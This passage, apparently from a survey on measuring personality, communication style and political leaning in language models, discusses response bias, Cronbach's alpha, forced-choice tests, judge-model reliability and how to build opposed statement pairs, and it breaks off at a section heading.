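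The correlation also gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from response bias:

bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2.

For extraversion, this share is (1 + 0.81) / 2, or about 90%, among models and (1 − 0.75) / 2, or about 13%, among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% among models and from 9% to 16% among people.

These percentages describe the two components of the answers, not the final Big Five scores. In a nearly balanced questionnaire such as the IPIP-NEO, most of the bias cancels. For neuroticism, the bias share among models is 84%, but only a tenth of each model's bias reaches its final score. Leaving noise aside, bias explains only about 5% of the differences between the models' final neuroticism scores. "Largely a measurement artifact" is therefore too strong for scores from a balanced questionnaire. It fits questionnaires with few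 or no reverse-keyed items much better, and researchers have given many of those to language models.

### Why is high internal consistency no proof of a trait?

Researchers often defend a test by showing that its items agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items after recoding, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

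Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would call excellent.

Suppose one model answers 5 to every question and another answers 2, both ignoring the content. On ten forward-keyed items about worrying, the first model scores higher every time, so the results are perfectly consistent. If five of the items are reverse-keyed instead, the first model scores 5 on the forward-keyed items and, after recoding, 1 on the others, while the second scores 2 and 4. The first model now appears more anxious on half the items and the second on the other half, so the consistency disappears even though neither model has changed its answers.

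Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They added 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking to the five Big Five scales, for a total of 29 instruments with between 0% and about 60% reverse-keyed items. Among models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had a lower average item correlation (r = −0.95). On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the average item correlation was 0.61 and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, where the bias cancels, the average item correlation fell to near zero, which leaves little coherent difference between the models.

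The same relationship was much weaker among people (−0.41). People's answers were less consistent than the models' on one-sided instruments and more consistent on balanced ones, as we would expect if people respond to the content.

The correlation among models stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 under ten ways of presenting the questions and reading the answers. Models often handle negation badly, but this doesn't explain the result either, since removing reverse-keyed items with words such as "not" barely changed the Big Five correlations. Behavioral tasks had the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to answer B appears risk-seeking.

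This doesn't contradict the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for the IPIP-NEO. That questionnaire is nearly balanced, so response bias alone could hardly have produced their results. They varied the prompts within one model, and its answers changed with the prompts. The test's length also raised the reliability, since with 60 items per trait, an average item correlation of just 0.24 gives an alpha of 0.95. A model can take on a described personality coherently even if response bias mostly explains how its default answers differ from other models'.

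Repeatable profiles don't show whether a test measures a trait or a response bias, because both can be stable. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (2026) calls reproducible, model-specific answer patterns the most robust finding in this research. For example, one study it reviews classified ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3 as different Myers-Briggs types, and the results were stable over repeated tests. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, especially within one questionnaire.

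### How far does this apply to leading models?

The 46 open models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and half of the panel has at most about 7.5 billion. Few people use models this small as their main chatbot. The ten proprietary models are three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, but more weakly, and ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

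The proprietary models also had about half as much bias as the open models, averaging 0.23 compared with 0.48 on the instruments that contain both kinds of item. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. They were still less stable on the risk instruments than on the personality instruments. Among the open models, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

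The bias share also depends on how much the models differ in the trait. If developers trained all their models to be equally calm and kind, the bias share would be 100% even if every bias were tiny. A high share therefore means that score differences between models are a poor basis for saying that one is calmer than another, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's low neuroticism score is wrong.

Meyer and colleagues tested each model only in its default state, at temperature zero. They argue that this state matters most for actual use, but a product's system prompt may change it. Their formula doesn't account for other habits, such as choosing the middle of the scale or its extremes. They leave open whether models lack stable traits or whether questionnaires written for people can't detect them. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a program with no experience of parties.

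### Is the bias a tendency to agree?

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence or agreement bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in surveys. One might expect the same of chatbots, since they often go along with their users.

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024) found that nine models generally failed to reproduce the biases known from surveys of people. Meyer and colleagues found that some models chose high answers too often and others chose low ones too often, whereas a general tendency to please would have pushed them all the same way.

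Braun asked five models, including GPT-4o, to classify legal texts in English, German and Polish, and worded each question in several ways. The neutral version asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void". The yes-or-no versions asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, all five models answered "no" to the first two yes-or-no versions more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral version. For GPT-4o, the number of these answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394 when the question simply asked for yes or no. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

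Braun concludes that the models have a bias towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The answers to the "disagree" questions don't support this well. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "valid" 2,129 times. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "no, I don't disagree" 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. The English results look more like a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains, though some models may have misread "disagree". The neutral version is also an imperfect baseline, because it always listed the same option first and models may favor the first option.

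Either reading is the opposite of the human tendency to agree. The test used legal texts and questions with correct answers, so the effect may differ in size on personality items. But testers can't apply a standard correction for agreement to every model. They have to estimate each model's bias, which requires reverse-keyed items.

### Forced choice between equally desirable statements

Balancing the items doesn't remove social desirability bias. A model that favors socially desirable answers agrees that it keeps its cool and disagrees that it worries. Those answers are consistent across both kinds of item, so the formulas count them as evidence of a trait, low neuroticism.

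A forced choice between two equally attractive statements prevents a model from agreeing with everything and makes it harder to look good by picking flattering answers. For example, "Accept people as they are" counts towards agreeableness and "Enjoy hearing new ideas" towards openness. Both make a good impression, but the model can't fully endorse both, so picking the nicer one does little to make it look better.

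Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had six models rank groups of three similarly desirable statements. A forward-keyed statement earned 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. The models scored high in conscientiousness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism, as they did on a rating scale, but much lower in extraversion than on that scale. A model can rate itself as sociable without rating its other good qualities lower, but when it has to rank them, it tends to put sociability last.

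With this scoring, the points in a group of three forward-keyed statements always add up to zero, so a model can gain on one trait only by losing on another. A low extraversion score may therefore partly reflect high conscientiousness. Li and colleagues also report higher consistency for forced choice. For GPT-4o, for example, they report 0.92 with forced choice and 0.73 without it. These figures aren't comparable, because the first measures whether rankings stay the same when the statements are reordered, and the second measures the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers.

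Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, dealt with the scoring problem using a statistical model of choices. Each statement has an appeal, which is the respondent's trait level multiplied by a weight that is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer depends on

(appeal of the right statement − appeal of the left statement) / √2.

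The researchers estimated the weights and trait levels from all the answers together, so that a respondent can score high on several traits at once.

To build the test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of statements from 1 to 9, and an optimization program then selected 30 pairs. The statements in each pair belong to different traits and differ in desirability by at most 0.18 points. In some pairs, both statements are unattractive, such as "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". The model being tested answers on a seven-step scale, from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate.

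Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. They took the forced-choice test and also rated its 60 statements one by one, first with an instruction to answer honestly and then with one to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted ratings towards the desirable pole by a statistically significant amount in all 45 combinations of model and trait, but did so for forced-choice answers in only 4.

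However, the invented people's measured profiles usually correlated less with their intended profiles under forced choice than under ratings, though the correlation was mostly still at least 0.50. Part of this drop may come from the shorter test, since 30 choices provide less information than 60 ratings. Okada and colleagues suggest using ratings to recover a described personality under honest conditions, and forced choice when a model's answers may be skewed towards what looks good.

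The experiment tested resistance to an explicit instruction to look good while the models were playing a role. It doesn't show that forced choice reveals a model's own traits when it has no assigned role. The format can also introduce a different response bias. In the published list of pairs, all 12 agreeableness statements are on the left and all 12 openness statements are on the right. Eight of those openness statements are forward-keyed. If the models saw the pairs in this arrangement, a model that tends to choose the right-hand statement could look more open than it is.

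## How are differences in communication style measured?

Communication style is how a model answers, not what it answers. Researchers most often test where a model falls between brief and wordy, direct and hedged, formal and warm, and cautious and bold. They do this by comparing two models' answers, counting words and phrases, or asking a model about its own habits. When one researcher asked 25 models about their habits in 2026, the models' descriptions of themselves mostly did not match what readers saw.

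### Why not use a questionnaire made for people?

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out that Big Five questionnaires don't cover wordiness, formatting, follow-up questions or refusals. Psychologists have a questionnaire for communication, the Communication Styles Inventory (2013), which measures six dimensions and was tested on 1,230 adults. But *ProactBench* (2026) uses it to give simulated users different ways of talking, not to score models. Because the inventory was written for people, it is also unlikely to cover habits that only chatbots have, such as reminding users that they are talking to an AI.

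Users already compare styles informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, most of them technical, and found that 82% had tested models with their own prompts. Besides correctness, they most often looked at clarity and at how well an answer fitted their way of working. Researchers who want a more systematic comparison either derive axes from the models' answers or write new items about chatbot behaviour.

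### How does VibeCheck find an axis?

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) finds the axes automatically. It starts from a set of prompts, each with answers from models A and B and a record of which answer a user preferred.

1. GPT-4o reads the answers to five prompts at a time and proposes axes on which the two models differ, with a description of each pole, such as formal (low) and friendly (high). It then condenses the proposals into a list of the most common ones.
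2. Two judge models compare the answers on each axis. A pair scores 1 if A's answer is closer to the high pole, −1 if B's is, and 0 if there is no difference or the axis doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.
3. The system drops an axis if the judges hardly agree on it (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or if it hardly separates the models.
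4. A simple classifier uses the scores to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o looks at the pairs that the classifier got wrong and proposes new axes, and the process repeats.

The separability of an axis is the average score over all pairs. If A's answer is wordier in 48 of 100 pairs, B's is wordier in 12, and the rest are ties, separability is (48 − 12) / 100 = 0.36. The cut-off is only 0.05, so the axis could pass even if A's answer were wordier in 30 of the 100 pairs and B's in 25.

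Dunlap and colleagues also want each axis to matter to users, but they don't filter the axes for this. They assume at first that the axes matter, because they told GPT-4o to look for informative differences, and later measure how well the axes predict users' preferences.

They compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded, and found Llama friendlier, funnier, more heavily formatted and less inclined to comment on ethics. The axes identified the model behind an answer 80% of the time, against 72% for a fixed list of ten common axes. The axes predicted which answer users preferred only about 60% of the time, no better than the fixed list and not far above chance. The preferred pole also depended on the task. Humour and emotion were associated with approval in writing tasks and with disapproval in science and coding.

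The method has two weaknesses that newer models may not fix. A second run can produce different axes, which makes studies hard to compare. A judge model may also miss faults it shares with the models it judges. VibeCheck recovered most of the differences that 200 people had found between human and ChatGPT answers, but not ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

### A fixed list of 40 traits

Findeis and colleagues solved the comparability problem by giving their judge a standard list of 40 traits, some of them taken from VibeCheck. For each pair of answers, the judge picks the one that shows more of a trait, or neither. The score for a model is

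strength = kappa × relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer. In the example above, relevance is 60 / 100 = 0.6. The judge picked A in 48 of those 60 pairs, or 80%, and would have done so in 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The strength is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the same as the separability. The two measures always coincide when chance agreement is 50%, so both can be read as wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs.

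In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, differed from the one released to the public. The arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic, so it was wordier than the public version in almost every pair of answers. In earlier votes on the site, people had tended to prefer longer (0.16) and more structured (0.17) answers, though these scores were much lower.

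The arena version scored 0.97 for "more verbose" and −0.75 for "more concise". If the two were exact opposites, the scores would differ only in sign. A judge can call one answer wordier without calling the other concise, so testers should be careful about treating two such words as opposite ends of one scale.

Style also changes quickly between versions. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5-Chat used much more bold and italic text (0.69), while GPT-5.1-Chat used much less (−0.50).

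Some of these scores depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated GPT-5.1-Chat no more casual than GPT-4o (0.03), but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it far more casual (0.63). The two judges gave similar scores for bold and italic text and usually ranked the ten models in much the same order, with a median correlation of 0.83 across traits. Gemini agreed with two of the researchers on which answer was wordier in 95% of the cases where both saw a difference, but on which was more factually correct in only 64%. Judge models are therefore more reliable for traits that are visible on the page than for traits that require interpretation or knowledge.

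### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new items instead. Earlier researchers had found that personality questionnaires predict a model's behaviour poorly, possibly because human traits don't suit chatbots. Items about things chatbots do would rule out that explanation.

The questionnaire has 300 items on 12 kinds of behaviour, including flattering agreement, refusals and hedging. In 240 of them, the model rates from 1 to 5 how much it agrees with a statement such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible replies. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

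Contreras then applied factor analysis, the method behind the map of countries' values, to the 240 statements. Suppose that models which say they add disclaimers also tend to say that they give unrequested background and offer further help. Factor analysis treats all three answers as signs of one underlying score, called a factor. With five factors, it describes each standardized answer as

answer = loading 1 × factor 1 + … + loading 5 × factor 5 + remainder,

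and chooses the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between items. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the item follows the factor closely, and a loading near 0 means that it is unrelated. The analysis doesn't name the factors. The researcher does that by reading the items with high loadings.

Contreras kept the 100 items that had a loading of at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on the others, ignoring signs:

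| Factor | A high score means that the model says it | Items | Match between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages | 29 | 0.976 |
| Deference | stays within the request and withholds judgment | 26 | 0.973 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 16 | 0.968 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | 0.957 |
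| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 19 | 0.961 |

The choice of five factors was partly a matter of judgment. A standard statistical rule gave 19 factors, many of them tiny, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five because that solution was easiest to interpret and replicated best. The five factors account for 31% of the variation in the answers.

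The last column of the table comes from the split-half check. Contreras ran the analysis on runs 1 to 15, repeated it on runs 16 to 30, and compared each factor's loadings in the two halves:

match = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²),

where a and b are the loadings of the same item in the first and second half. Identical patterns give 1, and researchers conventionally treat 0.95 or more as the same factor.

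All five factors pass, but the check is easier than it sounds because both halves contain the same 25 models. Their factor scores barely changed from one half to the other, so the loadings could hardly differ much. The check rules out random variation between runs as the source of the factors, but it doesn't show whether 25 other models would produce the same five. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test, and most of the structure remained. Without OpenAI's four models, however, the match for verbosity fell to 0.61.

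Response bias is a bigger problem. About half the original statements were reverse-keyed, but in the published scoring key for the 100 selected items, agreement always raises a model's score for guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and always lowers it for responsiveness and deference. A model that tends to disagree with everything would therefore look responsive and deferential. It would even score as more responsive for denying that it follows instructions exactly and for denying that it treats them as a starting point.

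The factor scores show signs of a general habit of agreeing or disagreeing. The three strongest correlations between them, such as −0.63 between responsiveness and boldness, all have the sign that such a habit would produce. The other seven correlations are weak, so a single habit can't explain all five factors. Even so, the scales' high internal consistency (alphas of 0.93 to 0.97) is poor evidence that they measure what their names suggest.

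### Do models write the way they say they do?

To compare the self-reports with behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 casual prompts, four for each factor. In one, a user asks when the Roman Empire fell. In another, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. Each model answered each prompt five times, which gave 2,500 answers.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated these answers on five statements, one per factor, such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for". No judge rated models from its own company. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers on the same statements. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about the 25 models:

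| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges saw similar differences between models, but the models' self-reports were only weakly related to what people saw. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as less guarded than the average model, by about two standard deviations, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

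Noise in the human ratings explains only some of this. A correlation with a noisy measure can't exceed roughly the square root of that measure's reliability. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31, which limits the correlation to about 0.56, so 0.40 is fairly good. It is also uncertain, because with only 25 models the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, which limits the correlation to about 0.78, yet the actual correlation was slightly negative.

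The choice of prompts may have mattered more for guardedness. A question about the difference between a crocodile and an alligator gives few models any reason to be guarded. On the four prompts meant to bring out caution, the correlation with human ratings was 0.35. That figure is based on about seven ratings per model, and its interval just includes zero.

Contreras concludes that the gap can't be due to human traits, since the items were about chatbot behaviour. That follows, but the item format could still be the cause. The one-sided scales allow response bias, and the models' ranking on the 60 items with a choice of replies was unrelated to their ranking on the agreement items (an average correlation of −0.07).

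### Why did judges agree with the models' self-reports on responsiveness?

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. Some of the difference is noise, because the judges rated every answer and people rated only a sample of them. But correcting for noise raises the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26.

When Contreras held length, formatting and exclamation marks constant, the correlation with the judges rose to 0.67, which suggests that the judges weren't simply rewarding length or formatting that responsive-sounding models happen to use. Training may instead have given models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which shapes both how they describe themselves and how they grade others.

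The evidence for this is weak. If a single quality lay behind all three measures, the correlation between self-report and people should be at least 0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31. The observed correlation is only 0.18, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance. Comparing 0.53 with 0.18 directly gives p = 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors.

Even so, a developer who checked this questionnaire only against judge models would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it measures responsiveness well. As in tests of even-handedness, agreement among judges wouldn't reveal a mistake they all share, so people need to rate at least a sample of the answers.

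### What can be counted without a judge?

Length and formatting can be measured without a judge. Contreras counted the words in each answer, the headings, list items and bold passages per 100 words, and stock phrases such as "keep in mind". Models' self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). The judges' verbosity ratings followed the word count very closely (0.87), and people's ratings did so less closely (0.44).

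People may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do. The correlation between human ratings and length is 0.44, but because the ratings are noisy, it could not have exceeded about 0.56.

Hedging and formality are harder to count. *It's How You Ask* (2026) measures confidence from lists of confident and tentative words:

score = 100 × confident / (confident + tentative + 1).

An answer with six confident words and three tentative ones scores 60, or 100 × 6 / (6 + 3 + 1). The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the score depend on length. Among answers with no tentative words, one with a single confident word scores 50 and one with ten scores 91. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) counts signs of formality, such as words with Latin roots. It found that models wrote most formally in a school setting and least formally in a vlog, so a formality score describes a model in a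 particular setting.

Phrase counts can also fail to match readers' impressions. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and "consult a doctor" as signs of refusal, but people rated the models that used these phrases more often as less guarded (−0.42). Contreras discarded the measure, which had probably picked up polite deflections.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found similar mismatches in 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023. Answers with more cautionary phrases did not seem safer to readers. Answers with more numbers and names hardly seemed more factual, but longer answers seemed slightly more so. Of the 12 features the researchers counted, length had the strongest link to overall ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Half of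 the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the result may not hold for the much longer answers that current models can give.

In their written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later conversations.

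## How are test axes chosen and checked?

Testers take their axes from political theory, questionnaires written for people, statistical analysis of models' answers, or their own lists. They then need evidence that the two poles are opposites, that the items all measure the same axis, and that the scores agree with those of other tests. Psychologists run these checks before they use a questionnaire on people, but a test that works for people may not work for language models.

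### Where do the axes come from?

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn and colleagues base their test on political science theory. Political scientists define an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, so a model that argues for both sides has no ideology to place on an axis. Research on the US public also suggests that two dimensions describe people's politics better than one, so the researchers score economic and cultural issues separately. They took their items from the World Values Survey, whose designers documented and pretested them. Two of the researchers labeled each statement by hand and disagreed on some, with a kappa of 0.77 for left or right and 0.76 for economic or cultural.

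Existing questionnaires come with decades of corrections. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) combined 15 of them to test models for authoritarianism. The oldest, the F scale of 1950, had nine dimensions and drew heavy criticism. In 1981 the psychologist Bob Altemeyer replaced these with three: aggression against people whom the authorities disapprove of, submission to those authorities, and attachment to social conventions. In 2005 Friedrich Funke split up items that expressed several ideas at once. A scale from 2016 dropped items that overlapped with prejudice, because researchers want to use authoritarianism to predict prejudice, and a scale that already included prejudice would predict it automatically.

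Researchers can also start from the answers and use statistical analysis to find the axes. Factor analysis, which Contreras used for communication style, can reveal an axis nobody had thought of, but the result depends on which items and models the researcher included.

A tester's own list, such as the 100 topics OpenAI chose, is the quickest option and can cover current debates, but only the tester's judgment connects the items to the axis.

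### What does a good opposed pair need?

Many tests show the model two statements, one for each pole, and make it choose. The choice is informative only if the pair meets four conditions:

- Both statements are about the same point of dispute. "Taxes on the rich should rise" and "Taxes on the rich should fall" are. "Taxes on the rich should rise" and "Immigration should fall" are not, and many voters want both.
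- The wording is equally strong. If one side "should consider" a policy and the other "must never" allow it, a cautious model will pick the first, whatever its politics.
- The claims are of the same kind. "Rent control reduces the supply of housing" is a claim about facts, and "Everyone deserves an affordable home" is about values. A person can believe both.
- The model can answer "both" or "neither", and the tester records those answers separately from a refusal.

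Even careful researchers can miss pairs of statements that aren't exact opposites. Faulborn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a politically opposite version of every statement. One original statement was that it is good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. GPT-4's opposite was that it is "crucial" to have a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament and is accountable through elections. "Crucial" is stronger than "good", and the new statement combines two requirements, so someone who wants an elected leader to fight parliament would agree with only half of it. One researcher read all 178 rewritten statements and found two that GPT-4 had got wrong, but not this one.

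### Applying the conditions to Anomify's test

The data company Anomify ran a test of this kind in autumn 2025. It had eight axes with three pairs of statements each, and the company gave every pair to each model 100 times.

Anomify's prompt told the model to choose the more "factually accurate" option. This works for two factual claims, but when the statements are about values, neither is more accurate, and the model has to guess what the tester wants. When only one statement is factual, the instruction favors that one. A model might also judge that a claim has better evidence than its opposite without supporting the policy that usually goes with it. Anomify's scores therefore mix political preference with judgments of evidence.

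Asking a model for its opinion rather than for a judgment of truth may change its measured leaning. Faulborn and colleagues opened their questions in ten ways. GPT-3.5 leaned further left when the user said they would be really happy to have its opinion than when the user stressed the importance of correctly deciding whether the statement was true. The two openings also differ in emotional tone, so the request for truth may not fully explain the gap.

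Some of Anomify's pairs combine two claims in one option. Suppose one option is that the state should run hospitals and pay for them, and the other is that private firms should do both. A model that leans toward private hospitals with public funding matches half of each option. It still has to pick one, and the tester can't tell which half determined the choice.

Anomify scores its pair on Israel and Palestine as hawkish or dovish, but which side someone supports doesn't determine whether they favor force. A person can support Israel and oppose a military campaign, or support the Palestinians and approve of armed struggle. The axis has only three pairs, so this one makes up a third of the score.

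Three pairs per axis are very few. Debevc and colleagues consider the economic axis of the Political Compass Test noisy because it has only 18 items. If the items have equal weight, three of them give about √(18/3) ≈ 2.4 times as much noise. If a model's choices had nothing to do with the axis and each pair was equally likely to go either way, all three would still point to the same pole with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. On average, two of the eight axes would then show a perfectly consistent leaning that meant nothing. Running each pair 100 times doesn't help, because it only measures the same three choices more precisely.

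Repeating a test doesn't remove a model's preference for the first or second option, so the tester has to swap the two statements in half of the runs. Suppose a model picks statement A over statement B in 80% of runs when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. Its preference for A is the average, 60%, and A's position adds or subtracts 20 points. A tester who used only the first order would report 80%, and one who used only the second would report a leaning toward B.

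Einwiller and colleagues made a similar check by reversing the order of the answers on their agreement scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Across models, the rates of authoritarian answers in the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the average hardly changed. This result may not apply to choices between two statements, which are a different format.

### Are the two poles really opposite?

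To find out, a tester can ask about each pole separately. Take these two statements:

- Left: "The state should make sure that everyone has enough to live on."
- Right: "People should take responsibility for supporting themselves."

The model rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the tester calculates two numbers:

position = (right rating − left rating) / 2

joint agreement = (right rating + left rating) / 2 − 3.

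| Model | Left statement | Right statement | Position | Joint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 5 | 5 | 0 | +2 |
| Disagrees with both | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Has no view | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans left | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The first three models all get a position of 0. If forced to choose between the statements without a preference, each would pick the left one in about 50 of 100 runs, and a tester would call all three neutral. Yet the first model strongly supports both a safety net and personal responsibility, as many people do. A forced choice can also exaggerate a small difference. If the first model had a very slight preference for the left statement, it might pick it in nearly every run and appear strongly left-wing.

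With many respondents, the tester can correlate their ratings of the two statements, much as Meyer and colleagues did with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If the statements are opposite poles of one axis, the correlation should be strongly negative. A correlation near zero suggests that they belong on two separate axes. A positive correlation can mean that respondents who hold one view tend to hold the other, or that respondents differ in response bias.

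To help tell these apart, the tester adds a plain negation, "The state should not have to make sure that everyone has enough to live on". If the first model rejects this, it probably holds both views. If it agrees again, it is agreeing with everything.

Faulborn and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute this difference to how the statements are framed. But the answers need not conflict, since someone can want a generous welfare state that excludes people who turn down work.

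Their own score deals with such cases by treating the sides separately at first. For each side, they subtract the share of statements the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with. Neutral answers count in the total but not for or against. The final score is

bias = (support for right − support for left) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 80% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, its support for the left is 0.7. If it treats the right-wing statements the same way, its bias is (0.7 − 0.7) / 2 = 0. By their definition this is correct, because the model doesn't favor a side. But a model that answered every question neutrally would also score 0. The two support figures would show the difference, so testers should publish them along with the total.

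Models can also reject both sides. Barmettler had models vote on real Swiss referendum proposals, and two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, about equally often for progressive and conservative ones. These models would look balanced on a left-right axis, but an axis from change to the status quo describes them better.

### Ten statements scored in two ways

*AuAu* includes an unintended comparison of two ways to score opposed statements. Two of its 15 questionnaires measure the belief that the world is dangerous, and they contain nearly the same ten statements. Five describe a dangerous world, such as "Any day now chaos and anarchy could erupt around us", and five describe a safe one. Einwiller and colleagues list the five safe statements as reverse-keyed in one questionnaire but list no reverse-keyed items in the other, where agreeing that the world is safe therefore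 counts as believing it is dangerous.

A respondent who reads the statements and fears the world should agree with five and reject the other five, so the items should fit together only after one set of five is reverse-scored. The models showed the opposite pattern. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether items fit together, was 0.89 without reverse-scoring and −0.20 with it.

Models that agreed more with the dangerous statements therefore also tended to agree more with the safe ones. The questionnaires use different answer scales, one with five steps and one with six, but that could hardly reverse the result. The most likely explanation is a response bias, as in the personality tests. Some of the statements may also be compatible, since a model can consistently agree both that some people attack others for no reason and that most people are good.

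Einwiller and colleagues warn of a related problem with almost every scale they used. Rejecting an authoritarian statement or agreeing with a reversed item may not mean holding the opposite attitude. For example, a person who thinks police should avoid violence against suspects isn't necessarily against authority. Funke had argued that measuring the opposing attitudes would require separate scales.

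### Do the items belong together?

Across the 15 questionnaires, alpha ranged from −0.20 to 0.95. The four with no listed reverse-keyed items scored between 0.84 and 0.95. The other eleven had a median of 0.66, and only four of them exceeded the conventional minimum of 0.7, one narrowly. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in a different set of models and tests, so a high alpha on a one-sided scale is weak evidence that its items measure the same trait.

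Alpha also depends on the number of items, so a long scale can have a moderate alpha even when its items are only weakly correlated. The 44-item F scale has an alpha of 0.64, which seems nearly acceptable but corresponds to an average correlation between items of only about 0.04. In the 40-item Dogmatism scale, which has the highest alpha, the average is about 0.33.

These figures are also less certain than the published intervals suggest, because the analysis counted ten repetitions by each of 17 models as 170 separate respondents. Repetitions by one model are much more alike than answers from ten different models would be, and five of the 17 models belong to one family, Olmo.

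Einwiller and colleagues then checked whether aggression, submission and convention form separate factors in the models' answers, as they do in people's. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which specifies in advance which items should belong to which factor and measures how well the answers fit. The fit was poor for multiple-choice answers and somewhat better when the models answered in their own words. So the total score can measure how often a model gives authoritarian answers, but there is weak support for scoring the three traits separately.

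Items on one axis can also be unequal. "The rich pay slightly too much tax" takes only a mild right-wing leaning to accept, while "All taxation is theft" takes an extreme one. A simple sum gives the same credit for both. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates where on the axis each item sits. In its simplest form,

probability of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^−(position − difficulty)).

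A respondent at position 1 agrees with an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and with an item of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. Researchers can estimate positions and difficulties together from many answers. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) use this approach to measure socioeconomic bias in language models. They first estimate how likely a language model is to avoid each question, then estimate its leaning from the questions it did answer, so a refusal doesn't have to count as a moderate view.

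### Does the test separate groups whose position is known?

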